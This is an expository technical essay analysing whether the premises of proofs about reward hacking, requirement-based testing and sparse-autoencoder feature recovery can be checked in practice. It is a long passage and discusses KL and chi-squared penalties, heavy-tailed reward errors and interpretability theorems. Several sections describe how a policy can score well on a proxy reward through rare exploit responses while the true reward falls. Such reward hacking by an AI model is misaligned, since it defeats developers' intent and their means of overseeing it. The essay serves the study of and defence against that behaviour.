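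For an agent that takes many steps, the divergence has to compare how often the two policies reach each situation and act in it. Comparing only their action probabilities isn't enough. Suppose an agent starts in a safe state and at each step has a 0.001 probability of moving permanently to a dangerous one. The task also ends with probability 0.001 at each step, so the agent spends half its time in the safe state. If a new policy raises the probability of moving to 0.002, the action probabilities hardly change, but the share of time in the safe state falls to a third. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that penalties on differences between action probabilities, including the KL and chi-squared divergences, cannot in general guarantee an improvement. For a chatbot that writes one response to one prompt, the two comparisons are equivalent.

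### Can a developer check that the bound is positive?

Laidlaw and colleagues write that whether the bound can rise above zero "can be tested empirically". The bound contains three quantities, and only one of them, the proxy gain, can clearly be tested that way.

The divergence is harder to estimate. When the density ratio has no formula, Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's. A well-trained discriminator's log odds equal the logarithm of the density ratio, and averaging the ratio minus 1 over the new policy's behaviour gives χ². To keep training stable, they discard the highest and lowest 1 percent of the values before averaging. That is reasonable for training, but it would be a poor way to certify a policy, because the response that added 100 to the divergence could be among the discarded values.

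Calculating the third quantity, r, requires the true reward. The obvious approach is to have experts score a sample of the base policy's responses and treat their scores as the true reward. If 100 responses give a correlation of 0.8, and the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86. That would just be enough in the example with a breakdown value of 0.71, because the whole interval lies above that value.

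But the scores may not follow a bell curve. Suppose 1 response in 10,000 is a catastrophe with a true reward 1,000 standard deviations below the mean of the others, and the proxy rates it as average. The catastrophes raise the standard deviation of the true reward about tenfold, so the correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.08. A sample of 1,000 responses has a 90 percent chance of containing no catastrophe, in which case the experts would still measure a correlation of about 0.8.

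Laidlaw and colleagues also give a lemma that bounds r indirectly. If a learned reward's mean squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most a fraction ε of the variance of the true reward, then r is at least 1 − ε. An error of 20 percent of that variance would give an r of at least 0.8. Applying the lemma this way depends on the labels reflecting the true reward. If the people who supplied them overrate confident answers, the lemma establishes a correlation with their ratings, and the correlation with what the developer wants may be lower.

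Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on a chatbot and four simulated control tasks. They tried values of λ from one standard deviation of the proxy down to a hundredth of one, and lower still for the chatbot, and reported the value that gave the best true reward. They did not calculate λ from a measured r. Under the theorem, a λ of a hundredth of a standard deviation corresponds to r = 0.99995. The experiments are evidence that the penalty can work, but a developer without access to the true reward couldn't choose λ this way.

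### Preparing for the worst reward that fits

If r is known but the true reward is not, many true rewards remain possible. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, look for the policy whose worst-case performance across them is highest, which is called a max-min problem.

The minimum has a simple formula. In standard units, the true reward is

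T = rP + √(1 − r²) × W

where W is the part of the true reward that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The first part contributes r × proxy gain to the true gain. The second part depends on how far the new policy moves in directions that the proxy doesn't measure. Of the total squared distance χ², the proxy gain already accounts for (proxy gain)². The rest is available to make W worse, so

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

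The worst-case W gives low values to whatever the new policy does more often than the proxy gain explains. With a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 2, the two bounds compare as follows.

| r | Original bound | Max-min bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.45 | −0.37 |
| 0.3 | −1.16 | −0.65 |

The max-min bound is tighter on both sides of the breakdown value, but the breakdown value is the same because setting either bound to zero and solving for r gives the same formula. A developer who doesn't know whether r is above 0.71 is therefore no better able to rule out reward hacking, although the max-min bound puts a tighter limit on the possible loss.

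The max-min bound can be much tighter than the original when the policy moves no further from the base policy than its proxy gain requires. In the earlier example of the filter with r = 0.8, the grader is right 90 percent of the time. If the base filter decides at random, a new filter that always makes the decision the grader approves has a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1. The original bound guarantees that at least 75 percent of the new filter's decisions are right, while the max-min bound guarantees 90 percent, which is the true figure.

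Liu and colleagues treat r as a setting to choose, and acknowledge that there is "currently no principled method for selecting its optimal value". They trained policies with different values of r and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which gave values from 0.3 to 0.9 depending on the task. But r also defines the worst case. A higher r admits fewer possible rewards, so policies trained with different values have worst cases drawn from different sets of rewards. Liu and colleagues note that it is then unclear which worst case is meaningful.

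The choice of r matters a great deal. In a simulated garden where a robot waters tomatoes, the base policy earned a true reward of 6.0. Policies trained with r between 0.2 and 0.6 earned 6.7 to 8.2, while those trained with r at 0.1, or at 0.7 and above, earned about 1 or less. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value, which is sensible for tuning but doesn't establish the premise.

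At the chosen settings, the max-min policies beat the base policy on the measured true reward in all five tasks. But their worst-case returns were below the base policy's level in every task, so the guarantee never ruled out reward hacking. Liu and colleagues recalculated the worst case with r = 0.9 for two of the tasks, and it was still below the base policy's level in both.

The guarantee can become positive if we also assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights, which leaves far fewer possible rewards. In a traffic simulation, the positive guarantee depended on having the right list of features. A policy trained under this assumption had a worst-case return of 0.20 over rewards built from the proxy's features, but −0.12 over rewards built from the true reward's features, one of which was missing from the proxy.

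Liu and colleagues also had to deal with the premise about actions that the base policy never takes. The worst-case formula doesn't cover such actions, so they excluded them and reported separately how often each policy took them. In the garden, a policy trained with the original penalty took them 0.025 percent of the time. Its worst-case return was −1.51 without these actions. If the lowest possible reward were −10,000, including them would lower that return to about −4. In two other tasks the discriminator found no such actions, but Liu and colleagues caution that it may have missed rare ones.

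### Rare responses with enormous errors

RLHF usually penalises the KL divergence, for which neither bound holds. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask in *Catastrophic Goodhart* when a KL penalty is enough. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and their answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) with a > 0, and light-tailed otherwise.

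Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1. Errors above 10,000 then occur in one response in a trillion, and their average size is 15,000. A new policy that produces such responses once in 1,000 times, and otherwise behaves like the base policy, raises the average score by about 15. The KL divergence is only about

0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻¹²) ≈ 0.02

The policy can get the same increase in score with a smaller KL divergence by going further into the tail. If it produces errors above one million once in 100,000 times, the average score again rises by about 15, but the KL divergence falls to 0.0003. Kwa and colleagues prove that for every heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average can hardly rise at so small a divergence,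 so the policy gets an excellent score with practically no gain in true reward.

With a light tail, the same trick requires a large KL divergence. If the error exceeds t with probability e^(−t), producing errors above 10,000 one time in 1,000 raises the average score by about 10, but the KL divergence is also about 10.

The chi-squared divergence would detect both heavy-tailed policies, since it is about one million for the first and 100 million for the second. If the score has a finite standard deviation under the base policy, its average can rise by at most √χ² of those standard deviations, however heavy the tail.

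These policies exist, but training may not find them. A response that the base policy gives once in a trillion times is unlikely to turn up during training unless a series of gradually improving responses leads to it. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on the dynamics of training.

Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty makes the average true reward grow without limit if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. The best policy under a penalty of strength β multiplies the probability of each response by e^(score/β), up to a constant. If the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, the average of each rises by 1/β, so half of the increase in the score is real improvement and half is error.

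The guarantee depends heavily on the error being independent of the true reward. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward follows a bell curve with variance 1. The error is zero except when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, where it follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 4. The proxy is right on average at every level of true reward, and its errors are light-tailed. But a true reward above 10 has a probability of less than 10⁻²³, while a mediocre response, with a true reward between −1 and 1, gets a proxy score above 10 about once in two million times. Selecting for very high scores therefore selects mediocre responses.

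Real reward models probably violate independence too. Kwa and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Gao and colleagues in which optimising a learned reward eventually lowered the true one. Light-tailed, independent errors would not produce this. Kwa and colleagues think dependence is the likely explanation, though they don't rule out heavy tails in the reward models used in those experiments.

### What the tail of a score reveals

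Since nobody observes the error, Kwa and colleagues examined the tail of the score. They used two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The larger model also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chatbot. They compared the scores with a bell curve and an exponential distribution, and computed the Hill estimator, which uses the largest values to estimate how heavy a tail is. The scores of the chatbot's texts looked light-tailed. An outlier made the larger model's scores for random tokens ambiguous.

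Sampling reaches only a little way into the tail. In the 1/t³ example, the dangerous responses occurred once in a trillion times, so a sample of 16,000 texts would almost certainly not contain one. Kwa and colleagues therefore also ran a search that changes tokens step by step to raise the score. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chatbot was extremely unlikely to produce it. A policy that used this sequence 1 percent of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13, whereas the exploit in the theorem gains a large reward at a small divergence. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so a better search might find a more serious exploit.

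Even knowing the full distribution of the score wouldn't always show whether the error is heavy-tailed. If the error and the true reward are independent, a light-tailed score rules out a heavy-tailed error. If they are dependent, they can cancel. For example, a response with a true reward of −1,000,000 and an error of 1,000,001 gets an ordinary-looking score of 1. Kwa and colleagues consider such cancellation unusual and don't expect it in practice. It would be unusual if the two quantities varied at random, but a reward model that can't recognise a certain kind of harm will overrate a response by roughly as much as the response is harmful, so the two will cancel every time.

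A simple precaution is to limit the score. If every score lies between −1 and 1, a KL divergence of 0.02 can raise the average score by at most 0.2. But the true reward can still fall by any amount. Kwa and colleagues also warn that limits can do harm when the true reward is heavy-tailed. Their example is a trading system rewarded for profit, which would have no reason to avoid enormous losses if all losses beyond some size counted the same.

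### Many requirements instead of one score

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose to give up on a single proxy. Their framework, Aligned-PAC learning, describes the developer's intention by a large collection of requirements. Each requirement consists of a loss function, a distribution of examples and a threshold that the average loss must not exceed. A distribution 𝒯 assigns each requirement a probability, and the goal is a model with a small

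probability that a requirement drawn from 𝒯 is violated

The main example is a self-driving car that learns by imitating people. Its average imitation loss may improve because it predicts its position on wide, empty roads more precisely, even as it gets worse at avoiding rare hazards. With separate requirements for ordinary driving and for hazards, better performance on empty roads can't make up for collisions.

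The developer can then use sampling to check whether a finished model meets requirements that it was not trained on. One way is to draw new requirements from 𝒯, test the model on examples of each, and accept it only if it passes every test. Suppose all losses are between 0 and 1, and the developer wants 95 percent confidence that the model violates at most 5 percent of requirements by more than 0.1. According to the theorem, 120 requirements with 35 examples each are enough. If the model violates a requirement by more than 0.1, a test on 35 examples has at least a 50 percent chance of detecting it. If the model violated more than 5 percent of requirements by that much, each draw would have a more than 2.5 percent chance of exposing a violation, and the model would have a less than 5 percent chance of passing all 120 tests.

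A good model may fail this test by chance, especially if its losses are close to the thresholds. The calculation is also valid only if the developer draws the requirements after finalizing the model, so if the developer uses the results to improve the model, the next test needs newly drawn requirements.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a training algorithm that repeatedly trains a model and increases the weight of the requirements it meets badly, then combines all the models. The combination satisfies every training requirement if some single model could satisfy them all by some margin and training comes close to the best possible result for every weighting of the requirements. With 100 requirements and an advantage of 0.1 in each round, the theorem requires about 24,000 trained models.

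The theorem about training does not extend to requirements outside the training set. For a finite class of models, a standard argument shows that it can be extended with enough training requirements, but the number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of possible models. By this argument, a network with one billion parameters of 16 bits each would need more than two trillion requirements to bring the gap between performance on the training set and performance outside it below 0.05. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open which assumptions would reduce this to a practical number.

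The test of a finished model avoids this problem, and a developer can make its sampling premise true by using a fixed program to generate the requirements at random, so that new draws follow the same distribution. No comparable step makes r large or an error light-tailed. The test does not check whether 𝒯 represents what the developer wants. The 120 requirements might all be variations on a few themes, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua warn that an AI system used to write them could share blind spots with the model under test.

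Suppose 𝒯 omits a tenth of the requirements that matter and represents the rest in the right proportions. A model that violates 5 percent of the requirements in 𝒯 could then violate up to 0.9 × 5 + 10 = 14.5 percent of those that matter. The developer can reduce the 5 percent by testing more requirements from 𝒯, but this will not reveal the missing tenth.

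## Proofs that features can be recovered from a model's activations

A developer can't test a model for a problem that nobody has thought of. Studying the model's activations might reveal the problem anyway, but activations are hard to read because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts, or features, than its activations have dimensions, so each feature corresponds to a direction instead of having its own neuron.

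Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, give the example of a sentence that mentions a muddy footprint and a broken window. To predict the word "burglary", the model combines two features:

x = h₁ × (direction for "muddy footprint") + h₂ × (direction for "broken window") + …

Here x is the activation, and h₁ and h₂ are the strengths of the features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo this mixing. A common type computes

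z = TopK(W(x − b)) and x̂ = Dz + b

where W is a table of weights, b a list of constants and D the dictionary, whose columns are directions of length 1. TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. The result z is the code, which lists the active features and their strengths. Training adjusts W, D and b so that the reconstruction x̂ is close to x.

A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the directions in D are the ones the model uses. Recovery theorems are meant to provide that proof. They assume that a true dictionary exists, so that every activation is a sum of a few of its directions plus a small error, and add premises under which the SAE finds this dictionary.

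### Why the premises are needed

Suppose there are only two features, with "footprint" in direction (1, 0) and "window" in direction (0, 1).

Features can be recovered only if they are sparse. If both features are active in every text, with strengths that vary freely and can be negative, the activations fill the plane. Any two directions that aren't parallel can then reconstruct the activations perfectly, including (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). If most texts contain only one of the features, most activations lie on two lines that point in the true directions.

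The directions also have to be distinct. The coherence μ of a dictionary is the largest overlap between any two of its directions, measured by the absolute value of their cosine. Suppose "window" has the direction (0.99995, 0.01) instead, so that μ = 0.99995. The activation for a text with only "window" at strength 1 then differs by 0.01 from the activation for a text with only "footprint" at strength 1. If the rest of the activation varies by that much, no method can tell which feature is active.

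Finally, the two features must sometimes occur apart. If "window" is back at (0, 1) but both features always occur together with equal strength, every activation lies on the line through the origin and (1, 1), and an SAE can reconstruct them all with one merged feature. Similar merging can happen even when correlated features sometimes occur apart, a problem known as feature hedging.

### How many active features the premises allow

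Coherence compares directions two at a time. RIP compares larger sets, and requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most a given number of active features. If this holds with δ < 1 for sets of 2k features, then no activation has two different exact codes with k active features each. To see this, suppose that z and z′ give the same activation. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries and D(z − z′) = 0, so (1 − δ)‖z − z′‖² ≤ 0, which means that z = z′.

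Low coherence is one way to ensure RIP. In a set of 2k directions, each overlaps with 2k − 1 others by at most μ, and it follows that δ is at most (2k − 1)μ. This is below 1 if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

which is the classical condition for a unique code.

The condition is very restrictive for large dictionaries. With n directions in m dimensions, the largest overlap μ is at least √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))). For 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, this minimum is about 0.019, so the condition covers at most 26 active features, and only if the directions are spread as evenly as possible. If the directions are random, μ is about 0.12 and the condition covers only four active features.

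SAEs often use more active features than the classical condition allows. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) trained SAEs with 16,384 directions in 2,048 dimensions and 64 active features. No dictionary of that size can satisfy the condition for more than 24 active features.

RIP can hold for many more active features than the coherence condition covers, because that condition assumes that all the overlaps add up in the worst possible way. But certifying RIP is hard in general. A direct check for sets of 50 directions out of 16,384 would cover about 10¹⁴⁶ sets. Checking this way that codes with 50 active features are unique would require sets of 100 directions, and there are about 10²⁶³ of those.

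### Two recovery theorems from 2025

Chen, Sheen and colleagues proved that a simplified form of sparse autoencoder (SAE) training finds every true direction. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that recovery fails in general but succeeds under a certain condition. The two results rest on considerably different premises.

| | Chen, Sheen and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
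|---|---|---|
| Active features per input | At most a small constant | Almost never more than one |
| Directions | Random, and so nearly orthogonal | No two overlap positively |
| Occurrence | Every pair rarely occurs together, and all features are about equally common | Features occur independently |
| Conclusion | Training finds every direction | The best SAE recovers every direction and strength |

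Chen, Sheen and colleagues measure co-occurrence as the share of inputs containing one feature that also contain another. Their proof requires this share to be far below 1/√n for every pair, where n is the number of features. With 16,384 features, 1/√n is 1/128, or less than 1 percent. Features for Paris and France would almost certainly violate this requirement. The threshold seems to matter in practice too. In a simulation with 256 features, the share of features recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√n, or 1/16.

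The paper also proves a theorem about the data that holds however the SAE is trained and requires only that the directions have low coherence, not that they be random. Any two dictionaries that explain the data and satisfy the premises on sparsity and co-occurrence have essentially the same directions, except that one may split a feature into several. A developer who finds separate features for French cooking and French law could therefore be looking at two parts of a single feature for French.

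The training theorem requires a very large SAE. If each input has three equally strong features and each neuron is active on a fraction p of the inputs, the SAE needs about n/p³ neurons, or about 16 trillion for n = 16,384 and p = 0.001. The paper's simulations needed only a few neurons per feature. Chen, Sheen and colleagues attribute the difference to a simplification in the proof, which treats neurons as learning independently. In practice, once one neuron has learned a feature, the others are less likely to learn it again.

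They acknowledge that real features may not have random directions and that low coherence is hard to verify in real data. The premise that features are equally common is also doubtful, since some concepts appear in language far more often than others. In their simulations, the basic algorithm missed many of the rarer features when these occurred less than 30% as often as the common ones.

Cui and colleagues study a simpler SAE, with no constants and with the same weights in the encoder and the decoder. They prove that if the true directions form certain regular arrangements, such as opposite pairs, the true dictionary minimises the reconstruction error. Even with the true dictionary, the SAE's code can be wrong. In one of their examples, three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two mostly cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2) and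 the code is (0.5, 0.2, 0). This code reconstructs the activation perfectly, but it omits the third feature and makes the first, which is the weakest, look like the strongest.

Cancellation can't happen if only one feature is active. Cui and colleagues prove that the SAE recovers the features exactly as S, the probability that a given feature is inactive, approaches 1. But S has to be extremely close to 1. If 50 of 16,384 features are active on average, S is 0.997, yet the chance that an input has at most one active feature is only about 10⁻²⁰.

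The theorem's premise about directions is even harder to meet. The theorem assumes that no two directions overlap positively, because if they did, one active feature would partly activate the other. A space of N dimensions can hold at most 2N such directions, which is 4,608 for 2,304 dimensions. A dictionary of 16,384 directions can't meet this premise, however sparse the features are. An SAE with thresholds could filter out small unwanted activations, but the theorem doesn't cover such SAEs.

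### Replacing RIP with a counting condition

Mendoza-Smith designed an SAE in which each direction has only d nonzero entries, in positions chosen at random before training. Its guarantee rests on a different premise, that any 2k directions together use at least (1 − ε) × 2kd distinct positions. If the nonzero entries of each direction are equally large, ε < 1/2 is enough to make the code unique. If their sizes vary, the limit on ε is lower.

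Certifying the premise is also computationally hard in general, but simple counting can show that it is false. In a model with 512 dimensions, k = 64 and d = 50, 128 directions have 6,400 nonzero entries in total but only 512 positions for them, so ε is at least 0.92. Mendoza-Smith estimated the relevant quantities on a range of trained SAEs, and none met the condition. The SAEs still reconstructed the activations well enough to preserve much of the language model's performance. Mendoza-Smith presents the theorem as motivation for the design, not as a certificate.

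Both RIP and this condition cover every combination of features, including ones that never occur. Mendoza-Smith separately checked only features that were active together on real text. For d = 7 and sets of 64 directions, the median ε was 0.36, but the theorem requires sets of 128.

### Agreement between training runs

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a theorem about whether two SAEs trained separately on the same distribution find the same features, apart from differences in order and sign. The theorem needs only the combinations of features that occur in the data, but in exchange it does not show that the SAEs find the true features. Developers can measure agreement between SAEs without knowing the true features. Many uses of SAEs require at least this agreement, because if two SAEs lead to conflicting explanations of how a model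 works, at least one explanation is wrong.

Agreement on the dictionary does not ensure agreement on the codes. Nelson and colleagues prove that there are dictionaries for which every SAE encoder has a rival that reconstructs the activations equally well but activates different features on some inputs. Their construction can be illustrated with four directions in a plane:

a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), c = (0.89, 0.45), d = (0.45, 0.89)

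The activation (3, 3) equals both 3a + 3b and about 2.24c + 2.24d. Both codes have two active features and, before rounding, reconstruct the activation exactly.

This is an existence proof, so it doesn't show that trained SAEs have such dictionaries. The construction puts all the directions in a space of only k dimensions. For the SAEs in the paper's experiments, that would mean fitting 4,096 directions into 40 of the 768 available dimensions.

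To exclude dictionaries like this one, Nelson and colleagues introduce approximate RIP. It requires that, for practically every pair of random inputs, the directions of all features active in either input satisfy the RIP inequality with δ < 1. With 4,096 directions and 40 active features per input, full RIP would cover about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 directions. A million inputs form only 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, and a developer can check a random sample of them.

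The proof is geometric. The directions of the features active on an input span a subspace of the activation space. If two SAEs both reconstruct the activations accurately, each subspace of one SAE must lie close to a subspace of the other. Two subspaces of the same SAE that have exactly one feature in common meet in a line that points in that feature's direction. The matching subspaces in the other SAE must meet in nearly the same line, which identifies the matching feature. Approximate RIP keeps the subspaces from being almost parallel, which would make the line of intersection unreliable.

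This argument needs several other premises:

- For every feature, some pair of inputs must have that feature in common and no other.
- The strengths must vary enough within each combination of active features to determine the whole patch.
- The activations must be bounded.
- The reconstruction error must stay below a limit on practically every input.

A developer can confirm the premise about shared features by finding suitable pairs. The premise about strengths is much harder to check because most exact combinations of 40 features probably occur once or never in a sample.

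Nelson and colleagues corrected the premise about strengths after the paper was accepted. While formalising the proof in Lean with help from GPT-6 Astra, they found that the original premise was too weak. It required a varied batch of inputs for each combination of features in one SAE, but those inputs might activate different combinations in the other SAE. The new premise requires the strengths to fill a region of positive volume, so that some varied batch also activates a single combination in the other SAE. They have checked the matching argument in Lean, but not the step that derives such a batch from the new premise.

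### Do trained SAEs meet the error limit?

The theorem requires that the length of the reconstruction error is at most

ζ(1 − δ)α/(8√k × (α + 2)), where α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²)

and ζ measures how varied the strengths are. The limit is most generous when δ = 0. Nelson and colleagues scale the activations to length 1, so ζ can then hardly exceed 1. With k = 40, the error has to stay below about 0.007.

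On the language model Pythia-160M, their most accurate SAE had an average squared error of 0.148, or a typical error of 0.38. This is more than fifty times the limit, so the premise is false for these SAEs and the theorem does not apply to them.

The limit that the proof can guarantee is far stricter still, because the proof allows for the worst way the second SAE could divide the inputs among about 10⁹⁶ combinations of features. Even in the best case, the ζ it derives is below 10⁻³⁹⁰⁰. The theorem shows that agreement becomes perfect as the error goes to zero, but it gives no useful bound for an SAE of this size.

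SAEs from different runs can agree with each other even when their error exceeds the limit. On simulated data with random directions, one version had a typical error of about 0.03, several times the limit, yet its dictionaries matched almost perfectly across runs.

### What the measured RIP score can establish

Finding δ for a set of directions means computing the eigenvalues of the table of their overlaps. If the directions are orthogonal, all the eigenvalues are 1, and δ is the largest deviation from 1. Nelson and colleagues measure the average squared deviation instead:

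score = average of (eigenvalue − 1)²

As a shortcut, they also replace pairs of inputs with the 80 features that have the largest values before TopK on each input, since these are likely to include directions that overlap strongly.

Because the score is an average, it can be small even when one deviation is large. Suppose that two of 80 directions are identical and the rest are orthogonal to them and to each other. The identical pair produces one eigenvalue of 0 and one of 2, so δ = 1 and the premise fails, yet the score is only 2/80 = 0.025. To rule out δ ≥ 1 for 80 directions, the score would have to be below 1/79, or about 0.013.

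The lowest average score on Pythia was 0.114, nine times too high to rule this out. The premise could still be true, because eighty random directions in 768 dimensions would have a similar score, about 0.103, and would satisfy it. Their eigenvalues would typically lie between 0.46 and 1.75, which gives δ ≈ 0.75.

A developer could check whether the sampled pairs satisfy the condition by computing the smallest and largest eigenvalues, which is quick for 80 directions. A large enough sample could show that violations are rare, but the theorem requires practically every pair to satisfy the condition.

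The experiments compared four versions of the SAE on Pythia. The standard one allows only positive strengths, and such SAEs often learn two opposite directions for what could be one feature. The other three also allow negative strengths. One of them adds a training penalty on the RIP score, and another combines that penalty with an encoder that refines the code in five steps.

| Version | Squared error | RIP score | Dictionary agreement | Code agreement |
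|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative strengths | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With RIP penalty | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With penalty and five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

Dictionary agreement is the average cosine between matched directions from two runs, ignoring signs. Code agreement is the number of active features the two runs share, divided by the number active in either. A value of 0.631 means that the runs share about 31 of the 40 features active in each, and 0.375 means they share about 22.

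Allowing negative strengths changed agreement the most. The penalty lowered the RIP score but also lowered both kinds of agreement, except on the vision model DINOv2, where it raised code agreement from 0.524 to 0.585. On Pythia, the five-step encoder had the smallest reconstruction error and a better RIP score than the standard version, but the lowest agreement, so these two improvements were not enough to increase agreement. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the main remaining obstacle is optimisation, meaning that training settles on different solutions in different runs.

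They also tested the dictionaries with a separate algorithm that picks the active features one at a time. With this algorithm, the penalty raised code agreement on Pythia from 0.398 to 0.472. The penalty seems to make the codes easier to determine from the dictionary, but the SAE's own encoder doesn't use this.

### What agreement leaves out

Two training runs can produce SAEs with the same wrong feature. If "footprint" and "window" always occur together with equal strength, both SAEs can learn a single direction that merges them. This merged feature can satisfy all the premises of the theorem, because the premises are about the features the SAEs have learned. Nelson and colleagues state that their result does not show that an SAE recovers the true features.

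The proofs also do not guarantee that two SAEs that agree on one dataset will agree on data from a different distribution. Suppose a new input activates 20 features from one familiar input and 20 from another. The near-orthogonality check on that pair included all 40 directions, so they are nearly orthogonal to each other. But to distinguish the new code from the code of a third input, the directions from all three familiar inputs must be nearly orthogonal together, and the check covers only two inputs at a time. An unusual request that combines familiar concepts in a new way may therefore get different codes from two SAEs that agreed on all the data a developer had tested.

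### Checking the premise on the wrong dictionary

Nelson and colleagues can check their premise, the restricted isometry property (RIP), by measuring a learned dictionary, because their theorem is about learned dictionaries. Using the same measurement to support a theorem about the true dictionary is circular, because it assumes that the learned dictionary matches the true one.

*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) trained an SAE with 2,048 directions on the activations of a small reasoning model as it solved maths problems, to find directions that correspond to behaviours such as reflection, where the model rechecks an earlier step. To justify the method, the paper proves that the SAE recovers the true directions, up to order and scale, if the true dictionary has low coherence μ and each activation uses only a small number k of its directions.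 The proof requires (2k − 1)μ to be below 1, the same classical condition, which noise makes stricter.

Since nobody can observe the true dictionary, Zhang and colleagues measured coherence and sparsity on the one their SAE had learned. They report that both were within the theorem's limits, and argue that the learned dictionary is a reliable stand-in because the reconstruction error was low. But the theorem guarantees that the learned dictionary resembles the true one only if the premises hold, so using the learned dictionary to establish those premises is circular.

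The check can pass when the premise is false. Suppose the true directions are (1, 0) and (0.99995, 0.01), and some texts contain both features. With k = 2 and μ = 0.99995, (2k − 1)μ is about 3, so the premise fails. An SAE that has learned the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can still reconstruct every activation in the plane exactly. Its dictionary has a coherence of 0 and passes the check, even though (0, 1) is almost at right angles to both true directions.

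A test is sound if the guarantee holds whenever the test accepts, and complete if the test accepts whenever the premise is true. With enough data and successful training, Zhang and colleagues' check is complete but not sound. It is complete because, under the theorem's premises, the learned dictionary is close to the true one and has nearly the same coherence. A developer can learn more from a failure than from a pass, since a failure means that either the premises are false or training did not reach the solution the theorem describes.

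Zhang and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on the theorem. They averaged several of the directions associated with reflection and varied the strength of this averaged direction while the model worked on competition problems. The number of reflection steps fell from 90.5 to 58.6 at one extreme and rose to 166.9 at the other. A developer can therefore use the averaged direction to change how much the model reflects. The experiment doesn't show that the SAE recovered the true features, because a mixture of several true directions could have the same effect.

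## Proofs about what no finite sample can show

A developer who finds that a check is unsound cannot always replace it with a better one. For some premises, statisticians have proved that any test that rarely accepts the premise when it is false will also rarely accept it when it is true, however much data the test uses.

### The two-distribution argument

The standard proof compares two distributions. The premise is true of the first. The second is the same except that, with a small probability η, it produces something else, and the author of the proof can make this rare component as bad as necessary. A sample of n draws from the second distribution misses the rare component with probability

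(1 − η)ⁿ

With η at one in a million and n = 100,000, this is about 90 percent. Such a sample contains nothing that distinguishes the two distributions.

A test that accepts the first distribution 95 percent of the time therefore accepts the second at least 86 percent of the time, even though the premise is false for the second. If the test must accept the second at most 5 percent of the time, it can accept the first at most 5.5 percent of the time. The component could be rarer still, which brings this limit down to 5 percent, the same rate the developer would get by ignoring the data and accepting at random one time in 20.

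How much the rare component matters depends on the quantity in the premise. Suppose one user request in a million is a particular text that had a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ in training.

| Quantity | Effect of the rare text |
|---|---|
| Failure rate | Rises by at most 0.000001 |
| KL divergence | Rises by about 0.00002 |
| Chi-squared divergence | Rises by about 1,000 |
| Largest density ratio | Rises to one billion |

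A smaller training probability makes the last two quantities as large as you like, and at zero the KL divergence becomes infinite too. The smallest margin is just as sensitive, because one harmful text with nearly the same activations as a harmless one reduces it to almost zero. A sample is enough to estimate the average of any quantity with known upper and lower limits. This includes the failure rate, because each request counts as either 0 or 1.

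### Averages and one-sided statements

Without limits on how extreme outcomes can be, a finite sample cannot establish even a system's average performance. *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) proved this. Suppose a system earns 1 point on almost every task but loses 999,999 points on one task in a million, so that its average is exactly zero. About 90 percent of samples of 100,000 tasks would contain only gains, and a standard t-test on any of those samples would give complete confidence that the average is positive. If the loss were two billion points, the average would be about −2,000, and most samples would still contain only gains.

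Bahadur and Savage proved that if the true distribution could be any with a finite average, no test is more likely to detect a wrong value for the average than to raise a false alarm. *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency* (Romano and Wolf, 2000) notes that an effective confidence interval for the average needs some restriction on the distribution. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) lists other quantities that no sample can bound from above, including the variance and the largest possible value. So even if experts scored every sampled response perfectly, a developer couldn't certify the average true reward without knowing how bad the worst response can be.

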